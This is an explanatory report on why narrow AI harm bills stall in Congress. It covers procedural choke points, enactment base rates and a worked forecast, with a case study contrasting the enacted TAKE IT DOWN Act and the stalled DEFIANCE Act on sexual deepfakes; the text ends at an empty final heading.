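# Why narrow AI harm bills stall in the US Congress, and what that predicts for broader AI legislation

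## How a technology bill moves through Congress and where it can stop

The United States Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100. A bill normally becomes federal law only when both chambers approve the same text and the president accepts it. Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th Congress opened on January 3, 2025 and ends at noon on January 3, 2027. A bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

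Many of the artificial intelligence bills introduced in Congress are narrow, meaning they target one harm or one kind of AI product, such as sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of a real person) or companion chatbots (programs that act as a user's friend or partner). Broad bills set general rules for AI developers or AI systems across many uses. Narrow bills often have sponsors from both parties and few open opponents, yet only a small share become law. This is partly because several groups must act on a bill in turn, and at most points a person with the power to stop it can do so by not acting.

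Suppose a senator and a House member write a deepfake bill together. The bill would make it a federal crime to publish a deepfake of someone in order to harm them, let the victim sue the person who made the video, and require online platforms to take the video down within two days of a complaint. Lawyers call this last kind of rule notice and takedown.

### Introduction and referral

Nobody can stop the sponsors from introducing the bill. A House member and a senator introduce the same text in their own chambers, and each chamber sends its copy to committee. In practice, each chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, chooses the committee rather than the sponsors, by comparing the text with the subjects that the rules assign to each committee.

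The deepfake bill covers subjects assigned to two Senate committees. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* give communications, interstate commerce and the regulation of consumer products to the Commerce Committee, and civil liberties, copyright and civil and criminal proceedings to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate still sends most bills to a single committee, the one responsible for the bill's main subject. According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021), that is generally the subject on which the bill spends the most words. A sponsor can therefore influence which committee receives a bill by how they draft it. The deepfake bill goes to Commerce if most of its text covers the takedown duty, and to Judiciary if most of it covers the crime and the lawsuit. A bill mainly about deepfakes of candidates could go instead to the Rules Committee, which handles federal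 elections.

The House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) lists consumer protection and interstate communications among its subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* assigns criminal law, civil and criminal proceedings, civil liberties and copyright to the House Judiciary Committee. So both committees receive the deepfake bill, and the Speaker, who leads the House, names one of them as primary.

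The Speaker may set a deadline for any committee but rarely sets one for the primary committee, according to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually gives the other committees a deadline, after which the bill moves on without them. The primary committee can therefore hold a bill for the whole two years of a Congress, while the others can hold it only as long as the Speaker allows.

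### The committee chair

Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes two formal steps: an optional hearing, where witnesses speak about the bill, and a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber.

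Energy and Commerce rules schedule a regular meeting for the fourth Tuesday of each month, but the chair may cancel or postpone it after consulting the senior member of the minority party. The chair may also call extra meetings and must approve subcommittee meeting dates. The chair can stop the deepfake bill without a vote or an explanation by leaving it off the agenda. Chairs rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, so committees seldom vote a bill down in public. When a popular bill never gets a markup, the most likely explanation is that the chair did not want one or could not settle the text with the members whose votes the bill needed.

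A bill can still be delayed after a successful markup. The committee has voted to report it, but it reaches the House calendar only when the committee files its report, which can happen much later.

Members can get around a committee chair, but it is hard. In the Senate, a procedural objection can put a new bill on the calendar without referral to committee, but Oleszek notes that the bill would probably still need the committee's support to get floor attention. In the House, members can use a discharge petition. If a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (days on which the House sits) and 218 members sign, the House must vote on whether to take it up. Members now usually use the petition to discharge a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate, because this lets them control how the House handles the bill.

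The Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare ‘discharge petition’ is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026) counted 23 discharge petitions in this Congress by mid-June. Eight had reached the required 218 signatures, six had led to a bill or resolution passing the House, and one had produced a law. Since 1935, members had reached the signature threshold less than 4 percent of the time. The very thin Republican majority helps explain the higher rate in this Congress, since a few Republicans could join the Democrats to reach 218. Signing still has drawbacks for members of the majority. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said his first advice to members who want a bill moved is "Go talk to the chairman."

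The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) traces three discharge petitions since 2023 that led to laws, on disaster tax relief, Social Security benefits and the Epstein files. In each case the House passed the measure by a two-thirds vote under a procedure other than discharge. Petitions seem to work best when they push leaders to schedule something that a large majority already wants. A popular narrow bill would fit that description, but it is now too late for any bill without a petition already under way. A special rule must wait seven legislative days before a petition can start and another seven after the 218th signature. Only fourteen weekdays fall between December 7, 2026 and Christmas, and the House does not allow discharge motions in the last six days of a session.

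### The House floor

Once the committee has reported the deepfake bill, the bill goes onto a calendar, where many bills stay until the Congress ends. The majority party's leaders choose which bills the House considers. For a bill with wide support, they normally use suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments. Passage then requires two thirds of the members voting, or 290 if all 435 vote. Most bills that reach the House floor are considered this way.

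Suspension suits narrow bills because members of the minority party can supply votes and nobody can add amendments on the floor. But the Speaker decides who may make the motion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* states that no member has a right to make it. Losing the vote is less serious than not getting one, because under the precedents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, the Speaker can schedule a defeated bill again, or the Rules Committee can bring it back under a special rule.

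A bill that divides the parties usually comes to the House floor under a special rule, which lets it pass by a simple majority. The majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats on the Rules Committee, which works closely with the Speaker and can limit amendments or change the bill's text before debate begins. The leadership may therefore alter a compromise that a committee chair negotiated in markup.

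### The Senate floor

The quickest route through the Senate is unanimous consent. A senator asks that the Senate pass the bill, and if no one objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Leaders first send all Senate offices a message, called a "hotline", to find out whether anyone would object. One senator can stop the deepfake bill at this point by objecting.

A senator places a hold by telling the party leader in advance that they intend to object. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* (2017) distinguishes choke holds, which threaten a filibuster to kill or delay a bill, from holds meant to open a negotiation. Since 2011 senators have had to publish their written holds within two session days. Only 34 such notices appeared in 2015 and 2016, but the service warns that this undercounts holds because senators can also object by telephone, in conversation or through the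 hotline. The public record may therefore not show who stopped a bill in the Senate, even one with dozens of sponsors.

The majority leader can override a hold, but doing so takes time. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and it usually needs 60 votes to pass (the filibuster threshold). Up to 30 more hours of debate may follow. The Senate may have to do this once to take up the bill and again to pass it, which can take a week or more that the leader could use for presidential nominations and spending bills. A broad AI bill may fall short of 60 votes, while a narrow bill with 80 supporters has enough votes but still has to compete for floor time. The leader usually responds to a hold by setting the bill aside and letting the two sides negotiate.

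### The other chamber, the president and the deadline

A bill that passes one chamber must still pass the other. The second chamber's leaders can take no action on it or send it to a committee, whose chair is equally free to ignore it. The House and Senate can also pass different versions of the deepfake bill and never agree on one. When the second chamber does act, it usually accepts the first chamber's text unchanged. Otherwise the chambers send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee of members from both, where a majority of each chamber's negotiators must support a single text. Both chambers then vote on that text without amending it, and the Senate may have to go through the 60-vote procedure again.

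The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so a credible veto threat can stop a bill well before it reaches the White House. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Inaction after a final adjournment kills the bill, which is called a pocket veto. In 2026, this risk applies to bills that reach the president after December 22, or earlier if Congress adjourns for good before January 3. A president who supports a bill can still sign it after Congress has ended. The Social Security Fairness Act became law on January 5, 2025, two days after the Congress that passed it ended.

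During the lame duck session, between the November election and January 3, leaders have much unfinished business and little floor time. Sponsors of a bill that misses the January 3 deadline can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and referral, and the earlier hearings, markups and floor votes carry no formal weight.

### Must-pass bills

Sponsors who cannot get floor time often try to attach their text as a rider to a bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, usually the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) or a government funding bill. Riders avoid most of the obstacles above, because a senator willing to block a deepfake bill is more reluctant to hold up the defense bill.

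The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and the party leaders largely settle the final text of the annual defense bill in closed negotiations. Even if one chamber has adopted a rider, they can drop it without another vote. They commonly ask the chairs of other affected committees whether they object, so a chair who refused to mark up the deepfake bill in the spring may be able to block it again in December.

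### The legal terms that sponsors have to settle

Many disputes over AI bills are about their legal design, and the people who use the procedures above often oppose a particular clause.

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Suppose a state requires platforms to remove deepfakes within one day, while a federal bill allows two. If the federal rule is a floor, the state's stricter deadline survives. If it is a ceiling, the two-day deadline replaces the state's. A clause that overrides state laws "in conflict with" the act leaves most of them in force, whereas one that overrides every state law "relating to" deepfakes could also remove rules on election advertising that the federal bill doesn't cover. If the bill doesn't address preemption, courts work out what Congress intended. Companies that operate nationally tend to want a ceiling and one set of rules, while state attorneys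 general and many consumer groups want a floor, so either choice can lose votes.

Section 230, a provision from 1996, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or protect the person who made the post, so it would not stop the imaginary bill from creating a crime or letting the victim sue the maker. The takedown duty is more difficult because it makes the platform liable for someone else's video. Congress, unlike a state legislature, can write an exception to Section 230 into the bill. The protection covers information that comes from another party, so a chatbot company, whose own system composes the words, has a weaker claim to it.

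Under the First Amendment, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Fraud, defamation, obscenity and sexual images of real children are not protected, but speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and Congress replaced it with one that covers only lies told to obtain money or some other tangible benefit. A deepfake bill that requires intent and harm and exempts parody and news is likewise easier to defend in court, but it leaves more deepfakes legal.

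A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It can cover dangers that lawmakers didn't think to list in the statute. Critics argue that a company unsure of what is "reasonable" will remove lawful material to be safe, so the safety rule again raises a First Amendment problem.

A bill also has to settle who can enforce it. A private right of action lets injured people sue, in addition to any enforcement by state attorneys general or the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. Supporters want it because agencies have limited staff and can decline to act. Business groups resist it because they expect class actions. Sponsors can compromise by capping damages, giving companies time to correct a violation before they can be sued, or leaving enforcement to officials alone.

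## How often bills of this kind become law

Forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The best-known base rate for Congress is the share of introduced bills that become law, which was 2.6 percent over the last five complete Congresses. The rate is about 20 percent for bills that a committee has approved and about a third for bills that have passed a chamber. A forecast for an AI bill depends heavily on which of these rates it starts from.

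### Rates by stage

The totals below come from the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*. They cover only bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law.

| Congress | Introduced | Became law | Share of introduced | Passed the chamber where they began | Share of those that became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–16) | 10,223 | 329 | 3.2% | 979 | 34% |
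| 115th (2017–18) | 11,414 | 443 | 3.9% | 1,293 | 34% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 14,340 | 344 | 2.4% | 1,085 | 32% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,230 | 365 | 2.4% | 1,006 | 36% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 16,553 | 274 | 1.7% | 962 | 28% |
| All five | 67,760 | 1,755 | 2.6% | 5,325 | 33% |

The share of introduced bills that became law fell mostly because members introduced more bills. They introduced 62 percent more in the 118th Congress than in the 114th, while the number of laws fell by 17 percent. But the 118th also passed fewer laws than any other Congress since the Civil War, according to Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

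Over the five Congresses, 47 percent of measures that began in the Senate and passed it became law, compared with 28 percent of those that began in the House and passed it. This is probably because most bills pass the Senate by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, while a House majority can pass bills that the Senate will never take up. The gap was much smaller in the 118th Congress, when the rates were 32 percent and 27 percent. Vetoes explain very few of the failures. Of the 688 measures in that Congress that passed at least one chamber without becoming law, the president vetoed only 13.

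The rate for bills approved by a committee is harder to calculate. The official total of Senate committee reports drops from 656 in the 115th Congress to 336 in the 116th and 287 in the 117th, then returns to 654 in the next. The low totals probably include only bills with a written report. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) shows that Senate committees approved 161 measures in the first eight months of 2026 but filed written reports on only 35.

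That leaves three Congresses with usable totals. Dividing the number of laws by the number of committee-approved measures gives a rough rate of 25 percent for the 114th Congress, 29 percent for the 115th and 19 percent for the 118th. The count of committee-approved measures combines Senate reports with House reports on the Union Calendar (the House's list of bills that affect federal money).

These rates are somewhat too high because some laws never had a committee report. Following House bills from committee to enactment gives a lower rate. In the 118th Congress, 45 percent of the bills on the Union Calendar got floor action in the same year that the committee reported them, and 27 percent of House measures that passed the House became law. Multiplying the two gives 12 percent, which is a little too low because some bills reported in 2023 reached the floor in 2024. A reasonable estimate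 is that about 20 percent of reported bills become law in recent Congresses, and perhaps 15 percent in one as unproductive as the 118th.

The 119th Congress is on course for a lower raw rate than any in the table. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws for the first session, and the Congressional Record counts 34 public bills enacted between January 3 and August 31, 2026. Laws signed in January 2026 may appear in both counts, so the total at the end of August was at most 106. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, used data from GovTrack, an independent legislation tracker, to compare 79 laws in the first fourteen and a half months with a pace of more than 23,000 introductions over the full two years. At that pace, about 14,000 pieces of legislation had been introduced by then, and 0.6 percent had become law. The 14,000 includes resolutions that cannot become law, so the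 true rate was slightly higher.

A count taken partway through a Congress also understates the final total, because Congress passes many of its laws late. In the 118th Congress, only 34 of the 274 laws came in the first session. TribLive reports the same warning from GovTrack alongside its projection of about 130 laws for the 119th Congress, which would be the lowest total since at least 1973–74.

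### How many AI bills there are

Counts of AI bills differ widely because sources define an AI bill differently. The widest definition includes any bill with a section on AI. The Congressional Research Service used a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* (2023), counting at least 75 bills in the 117th Congress that focused on AI or had provisions focused on it. Six became law, or 8 percent, which is more than three times the rate for all bills. This definition raises the rate because it includes large spending and defense bills that have only a few paragraphs on AI and are very likely to pass.

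The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, keeps a list of bills that would regulate AI or direct the government to study it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2024 that the list for the 118th Congress had more than 120 bills.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts 25 federal AI-related laws from 2016 through 2025, compared with 150 state laws in 2025 alone. It uses data from Digital Policy Alert, a technology policy database, and counts a large package with several AI provisions as one law. Congress passed roughly 1,700 laws in that period, so about 1.5 percent were AI-related. Congress's interest in AI has grown much faster than the number of AI laws it passes. Stanford HAI found 5 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025.

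The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, gives the narrowest count. It lists one enacted AI bill in the 119th Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. The firm selects bills on certain topics, among them consumer protection, restrictions on AI developers, employment and orders to federal agencies, so its list is a poor guide to how many AI bills members introduced. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* also follows the status of federal bills, which it sorts into five groups by their aim.

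Steptoe's count of one law also leaves out AI provisions in larger bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 as a significant measure on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. If that act counts, Congress passed at least two AI laws in 2025. This suggests Congress has found it easier to direct how federal agencies use AI than to impose duties on private companies, as most narrow bills would.

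### Why the raw rate misleads

Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress almost no effort. Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) reports that senators introduced an average of 54 measures each in the 117th Congress, and House members more than 22. Members introduce many bills to state a position, please a group of voters or start a discussion that may take several Congresses. The failure of those bills is very weak evidence about the chances of a bill whose sponsors are trying to pass it.

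Many bills are also copies of one another. When a senator and a House member introduce the same text, it counts as two bills, but normally only one can become law. If the sponsors reintroduce it in the next Congress, the count goes up by two again. A proposal that has a companion bill each time and passes in its third Congress therefore shows up as six bills, five of which failed.

Copying is common among AI bills, including between the states and Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility (ACLU and CNTR, 2026) used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and found that proposals often borrow and refine each other's language. The sample runs from 2023 to April 2025 (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*). Because bills that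 share language are not independent attempts, counting each one as a separate idea would make AI proposals look less successful than they are.

The enacted bills are misleading in the other direction because many of them are short and have no organized opponent. Several of the laws that the National Archives lists for January 2026 are two pages long, including one on whole milk in schools and one on the budget of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Such bills raise the average success rate at every stage, and a bill that creates duties for large technology companies will usually do worse than they do.

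A statistical model can take some of these differences into account. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), John Nay studied nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513, or about 3.6 percent, became law. For each Congress, he trained his models only on bills from earlier Congresses, then predicted whether each bill would become law. One version scored each bill's sentences by their vocabulary, and another used only the bill's circumstances, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party.

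In Nay's models, a bill's circumstances at introduction predicted enactment better than its text did. When Nay used the latest version of each bill, the text predicted better, probably because committees and party leaders rewrite bills they intend to pass, so the later text is partly a record of progress. Combining the two worked best at both points. These results suggest that a narrow AI bill's sponsor, and whether a committee has begun to amend it, are better guides to its chances than how reasonable the first draft is. The models predict only whether a bill itself becomes law, so they count a bill that Congress passes inside another one as a failure.

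### Bills that become law inside other bills

Congress passes fewer but much longer laws than it used to, partly because leaders now combine many separate measures into a few large packages. According to Brookings, Congress enacted 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages in 1947–48 and 362 averaging 24 pages in 2021–22, so the total number of pages roughly quadrupled.

Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) gives the example of a stopgap spending bill from December 2024, which ran to nearly 1,550 pages and included provisions on health care, American investment in China and a football stadium in Washington. If it had passed, it would have counted as one law. Congress passed a shorter version instead. Only some of the measures it dropped became law anyway, which shows that riders are vulnerable to last-minute cuts.

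Political scientists call a bill that becomes law as part of another bill a "hitchhiker". Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, in *More Effective Than We Thought*, looked for hitchhikers by comparing the text of bills that had apparently failed with the text of laws. The usual measure of a member's success is how far the bills they sponsor advance under their own numbers. When the researchers also counted hitchhikers, they found that Congress was more productive than the usual measure suggests, and that credit for laws was spread more evenly between senior and junior members and between the parties. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

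The last finding matters for bipartisan AI bills because a Senate bill that cannot pass the House on its own may still pass as part of a House spending or defense bill. The result about parties matters too, because members of the minority rarely control floor time but can ask for a provision in return for their votes on a package.

The method is likely to undercount hitchhikers. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson noted in *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an account of their early work, that they had not yet considered bills that became law in part or bills whose text passed in a later Congress. Both happen often. For example, a committee may keep a deepfake bill's criminal penalty but drop the right to sue, and the sponsors may see that as a victory, a defeat or something in between.

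Newer research suggests that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. The Center for Effective Lawmaking describes a study of bills from both chambers that were substantially embedded in laws over the past 30 years. Taken at face value, its finding means that counting these bills would at least double the raw rate.

### A worked example

The imaginary deepfake bill shows how much these corrections change the estimate. At the average rate of the last five Congresses, each chamber's copy has a 2.6 percent chance of becoming law. Normally only one copy would pass, so the two chances can be added, and the proposal starts at about 5 percent.

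If a committee then marks up and approves the bill, the estimate quadruples to about 20 percent, the rate at which committee-approved bills become law. Much of that increase comes from learning that the chair and enough members already supported the text, rather than from the markup itself.

Including the chance that the bill passes as a rider on a larger bill raises the estimate from 20 percent to about 30 percent. The estimate would double to 40 percent or more if every kind of bill benefited equally from this route, but this one would benefit less. Defense and veterans' measures fit naturally into the defense bill, while a takedown duty for online platforms falls under other committees, whose chairs can object. The liability questions that make the bill hard to pass on its own also make it a target for cuts when leaders finalize a package. The size of the increase is a judgment, and any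 estimate from 25 to 40 percent would be defensible.

The same adjustment raises the 5 percent rate at introduction to between 7 and 10 percent. A bipartisan AI bill therefore has perhaps one chance in twelve at the start of a Congress and nearly one in three after a committee approves it. Of Senate measures that pass the Senate, an average of 47 percent become law before counting riders, although the 118th Congress's rate of 32 percent may be a better guide to the present one. These rates cover a full Congress, and a bill that reaches the same stage with only a few weeks left has a much lower chance.

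### Which bills to compare with

Too few AI bills have become law to check this estimate closely. If members introduced 120 narrow AI bills in the 119th Congress, about as many as the Brennan Center listed for the previous one, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act remains the only success, the rate would be 0.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 4.6 percent. That range includes the 2.6 percent average for all bills, so one success in 120 would not show that AI bills do worse than others.

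The uncertainty is even greater at the committee stage, where the numbers are smaller. One law from ten committee-approved AI bills would be consistent with a true rate between 0.3 percent and 45 percent. A second narrow law would double the observed rate. Duplicate bills make the real sample smaller than these calculations assume.

A forecaster can compare narrow AI bills with a more similar group than all bills, but each such group has a drawback. In the Congressional Research Service's count, 8 percent of bills that mention AI became law, largely because the group includes defense and spending bills. Another option is bills that, like narrow AI bills, have dozens of sponsors from both parties, but this group also includes commemorative coin bills and other measures that no company lobbies against. The closest match is probably bills that impose new legal duties on online platforms, but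 Congress has passed so few of these that the rate depends on whether one or two borderline laws count.

The best starting estimate is therefore the rate at which all bills that have reached the same stage become law, adjusted for known differences. For an AI bill, the estimate should be lower mainly if there is organized opposition to a specific clause, such as a private right of action or the preemption of state law. It should be higher mainly if the committee chair wants the bill or a must-pass bill has room for it. A bill with both advantages should be well above 30 percent, while one whose chair has refused a markup for two years should be far below the 5 percent it started with.

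## Sexual deepfakes: one bill became law and its companion did not

Two bills on sexual deepfakes each had lead sponsors from both parties, passed the Senate by unanimous consent, and had victims of the abuse campaigning for them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them, became law in May 2025. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible, passed the Senate in July 2024 and again in January 2026, but the House has never voted on it.

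### The states acted first

In 2004 New Jersey made it a crime to share a sexual image of someone without their consent, but few states followed until about 2013. By August 2025 all 50 states and the District of Columbia had some protection, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), from the state attorneys general's association (NAAG). Many of the early laws covered only real images. Virginia extended its law to deepfakes in 2019, and almost every state now has criminal laws on them, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association (IAPP).

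State courts also settled much of the constitutional argument about the crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists six states whose highest courts upheld these laws against free-speech challenges. Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny, and the laws survived partly because they required knowledge or intent and exempted matters of public concern. By 2024, federal drafters could copy a kind of criminal ban that courts had already upheld. They had no such precedent for requiring platforms to remove images, a duty that Section 230 makes hard for states to impose.

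Congress moved much more slowly. Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, introduced a federal criminal ban in 2016, but it did not pass. In 2022 Congress gave victims a federal right to sue, as part of a renewal of the Violence Against Women Act that leaders attached to a large spending bill. That law does not mention digitally altered images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether victims of deepfakes can sue under it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act created the federal crime nine years after Speier's bill and 21 years after New Jersey's law, although it took only eleven months from introduction to signature.

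### What each bill does

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead senators | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Dick Durbin (D), Lindsey Graham (R) |
| Lead House members | Maria Elvira Salazar (R), Madeleine Dean (D) | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D), Laurel Lee (R) |
| Main remedy | Prison for the publisher; removal within 48 hours | Damages from the person responsible |
| Who enforces it | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The victim, in federal court |
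| House committee | Energy and Commerce | Judiciary |
| Senate passage | December 2024, February 2025 | July 2024, January 2026 |
| House vote | 409–2, April 28, 2025 | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | Law since May 19, 2025 | At the House desk |

Both bills start from the 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which covers images of an identifiable person who is naked or engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The TAKE IT DOWN Act adds the term "digital forgery" for an intimate image that was created or altered with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The DEFIANCE Act covers similar forgeries, even those labeled as fake.

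To convict someone of publishing a deepfake of an adult under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors must prove that the person published it knowingly and without consent, and either intended harm or caused it. They must also prove that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern, and that the victim had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years. For images of minors, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors need to prove only that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish is a separate offense.

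The takedown duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual images. The law exempts email and broadband providers. A victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

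The law's criminal sections mention both intimate images and digital forgeries, but its takedown section mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service warns that a court could therefore conclude that the 48-hour takedown rule does not cover deepfakes. However, the law defines a forgery as a kind of intimate image, which suggests that the rule does cover them.

The DEFIANCE Act would cover people whom the criminal law does not. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks what members of Congress have said about the bill, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that the victim did not consent. The victim could claim damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was tied to sexual assault, stalking or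 harassment, or could instead claim actual losses and the defendant's profits. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. State laws could still be stricter.

Each bill's remedy also determined which committees received it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act amends the Communications Act and gives the FTC new powers, so the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican in 2024 and became chair in 2025. The DEFIANCE Act is mostly about lawsuits, so it went to the Judiciary Committees. Durbin chaired Senate Judiciary in 2024, but Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, has chaired House Judiciary since 2023.

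### What moved the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz presented the bill in June 2024 with teenage victims and their families. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into nude images, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Her story was a persuasive argument for a takedown deadline. Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student whose classmates had made similar images, also campaigned for the bill.

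The families' influence is clearest in the Senate. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, held the bill up in 2024 over vague language and broad criminal penalties. The critical history *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* reports that he negotiated modest changes and stopped blocking the bill after a public backlash that included pressure from victims' families. The Senate passed the bill that December. Leaders added it to a stopgap spending package the same month but dropped it when they shortened the package, so the sponsors had to start again in January 2025.

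The Senate passed the Take It Down Act again in February, before Melania Trump publicly took up the cause. She held a roundtable with victims at the Capitol on March 3, and President Trump endorsed the bill in an address to Congress the next day. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49 to 1 on April 8, and the full House passed it under suspension of the rules on April 28. The First Lady's support probably did more to speed the bill through the House than to get it through the Senate. It gave Republican leaders a reason to give the bill floor time and made it politically risky for a Republican chair to delay it.

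The companies that would have to obey the law mostly supported it. More than 100 organizations, including Microsoft, endorsed it, and Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok also did. The terms were easy for them to accept because the law protects platforms from claims when they remove lawful images in good faith, gives victims no right to sue platforms, and leaves enforcement to one agency. Large platforms already banned nonconsensual sexual images under their own rules, so the main new burden was the removal deadline.

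### The case against takedown on complaint

Most civil-liberties groups that criticized the bill accepted that publishing these images should be a crime, but objected to requiring platforms to act on complaints before anyone had checked them. In February 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other organizations sent senators a letter asking for changes to the takedown section.

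Their main argument was that the law gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful images. Suppose someone complains about a news photograph of a topless protest. The platform can remove it at no legal risk, but if it leaves the photo up and the complaint was valid, it faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. If the FTC pursued every violation, a platform that thought only one such complaint in twenty was valid would expect to lose up to about $2,650 for each photo it left up. In practice the FTC would pursue very few, so the expected loss is much smaller, but removing the photo risks only annoying a user. The 48-hour limit also leaves little time for review, and the groups expected platforms to rely on automated filters that cannot judge consent or context.

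The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives people no right to contest the removal of an image they posted, and it does not make those who knowingly send false complaints liable for damages. Copyright law, which has used notice and takedown since 1998, includes both protections. The NO FAKES Act, a pending bill on voices and likenesses, includes counter-notices, which let users contest a removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's takedown section also lacks the criminal section's explicit exception for matters of public concern, so it could apply to images that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing.

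Critics also feared that regulators would push encrypted messaging and private storage services to weaken their encryption. The law exempts email but does not mention these services, whose operators cannot see what users send. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown quoted Ashkhen Kazaryan, a lawyer at The Future of Free Speech, who called the bill "a powerful new tool for censoring lawful online expression". Trump made the fear of political misuse more concrete in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

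Perhaps the most telling objection came from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that helped write many of the state laws. It welcomed the criminal ban but declined to support the takedown section, arguing that people would abuse it and that it could hurt victims. FIRE, a free-speech group, compared the Act with earlier laws that Congress also wrote to protect children but that failed in the Supreme Court. One of them banned computer-generated child pornography so broadly that it covered images involving no real child.

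Supporters replied that the bill was narrow. A memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argued that a ban on nonconsensual intimate images fits within the First Amendment's existing exceptions, such as the one for speech integral to crime. Cruz's office stressed that a fake had to look real to a reasonable person before the law applied. These are good defenses of the criminal provision, and state rulings support them, but they are weaker on the takedown rule because a complaint can be mistaken or dishonest even when the definition is narrow. The sponsors could point out that a complaint must include a signed, good-faith statement, but the Act sets no specific penalty for a false one.

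The objections failed largely because nobody in a position to stop the bill took them up. After Booker dropped his hold, no senator withheld unanimous consent to demand a counter-notice, and suspension of the rules barred amendments on the House floor. The two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, were far short of the third of the House that could have blocked it. Opposing the bill was also politically difficult. Opponents agreed with half of it, and the other half was likely to hurt future users whose posts would disappear, while the teenagers who stood to gain were sitting in the hearing room. A business lobby might have fought over the costs, but the platforms had already endorsed the text.

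### Since the takedown duty took effect

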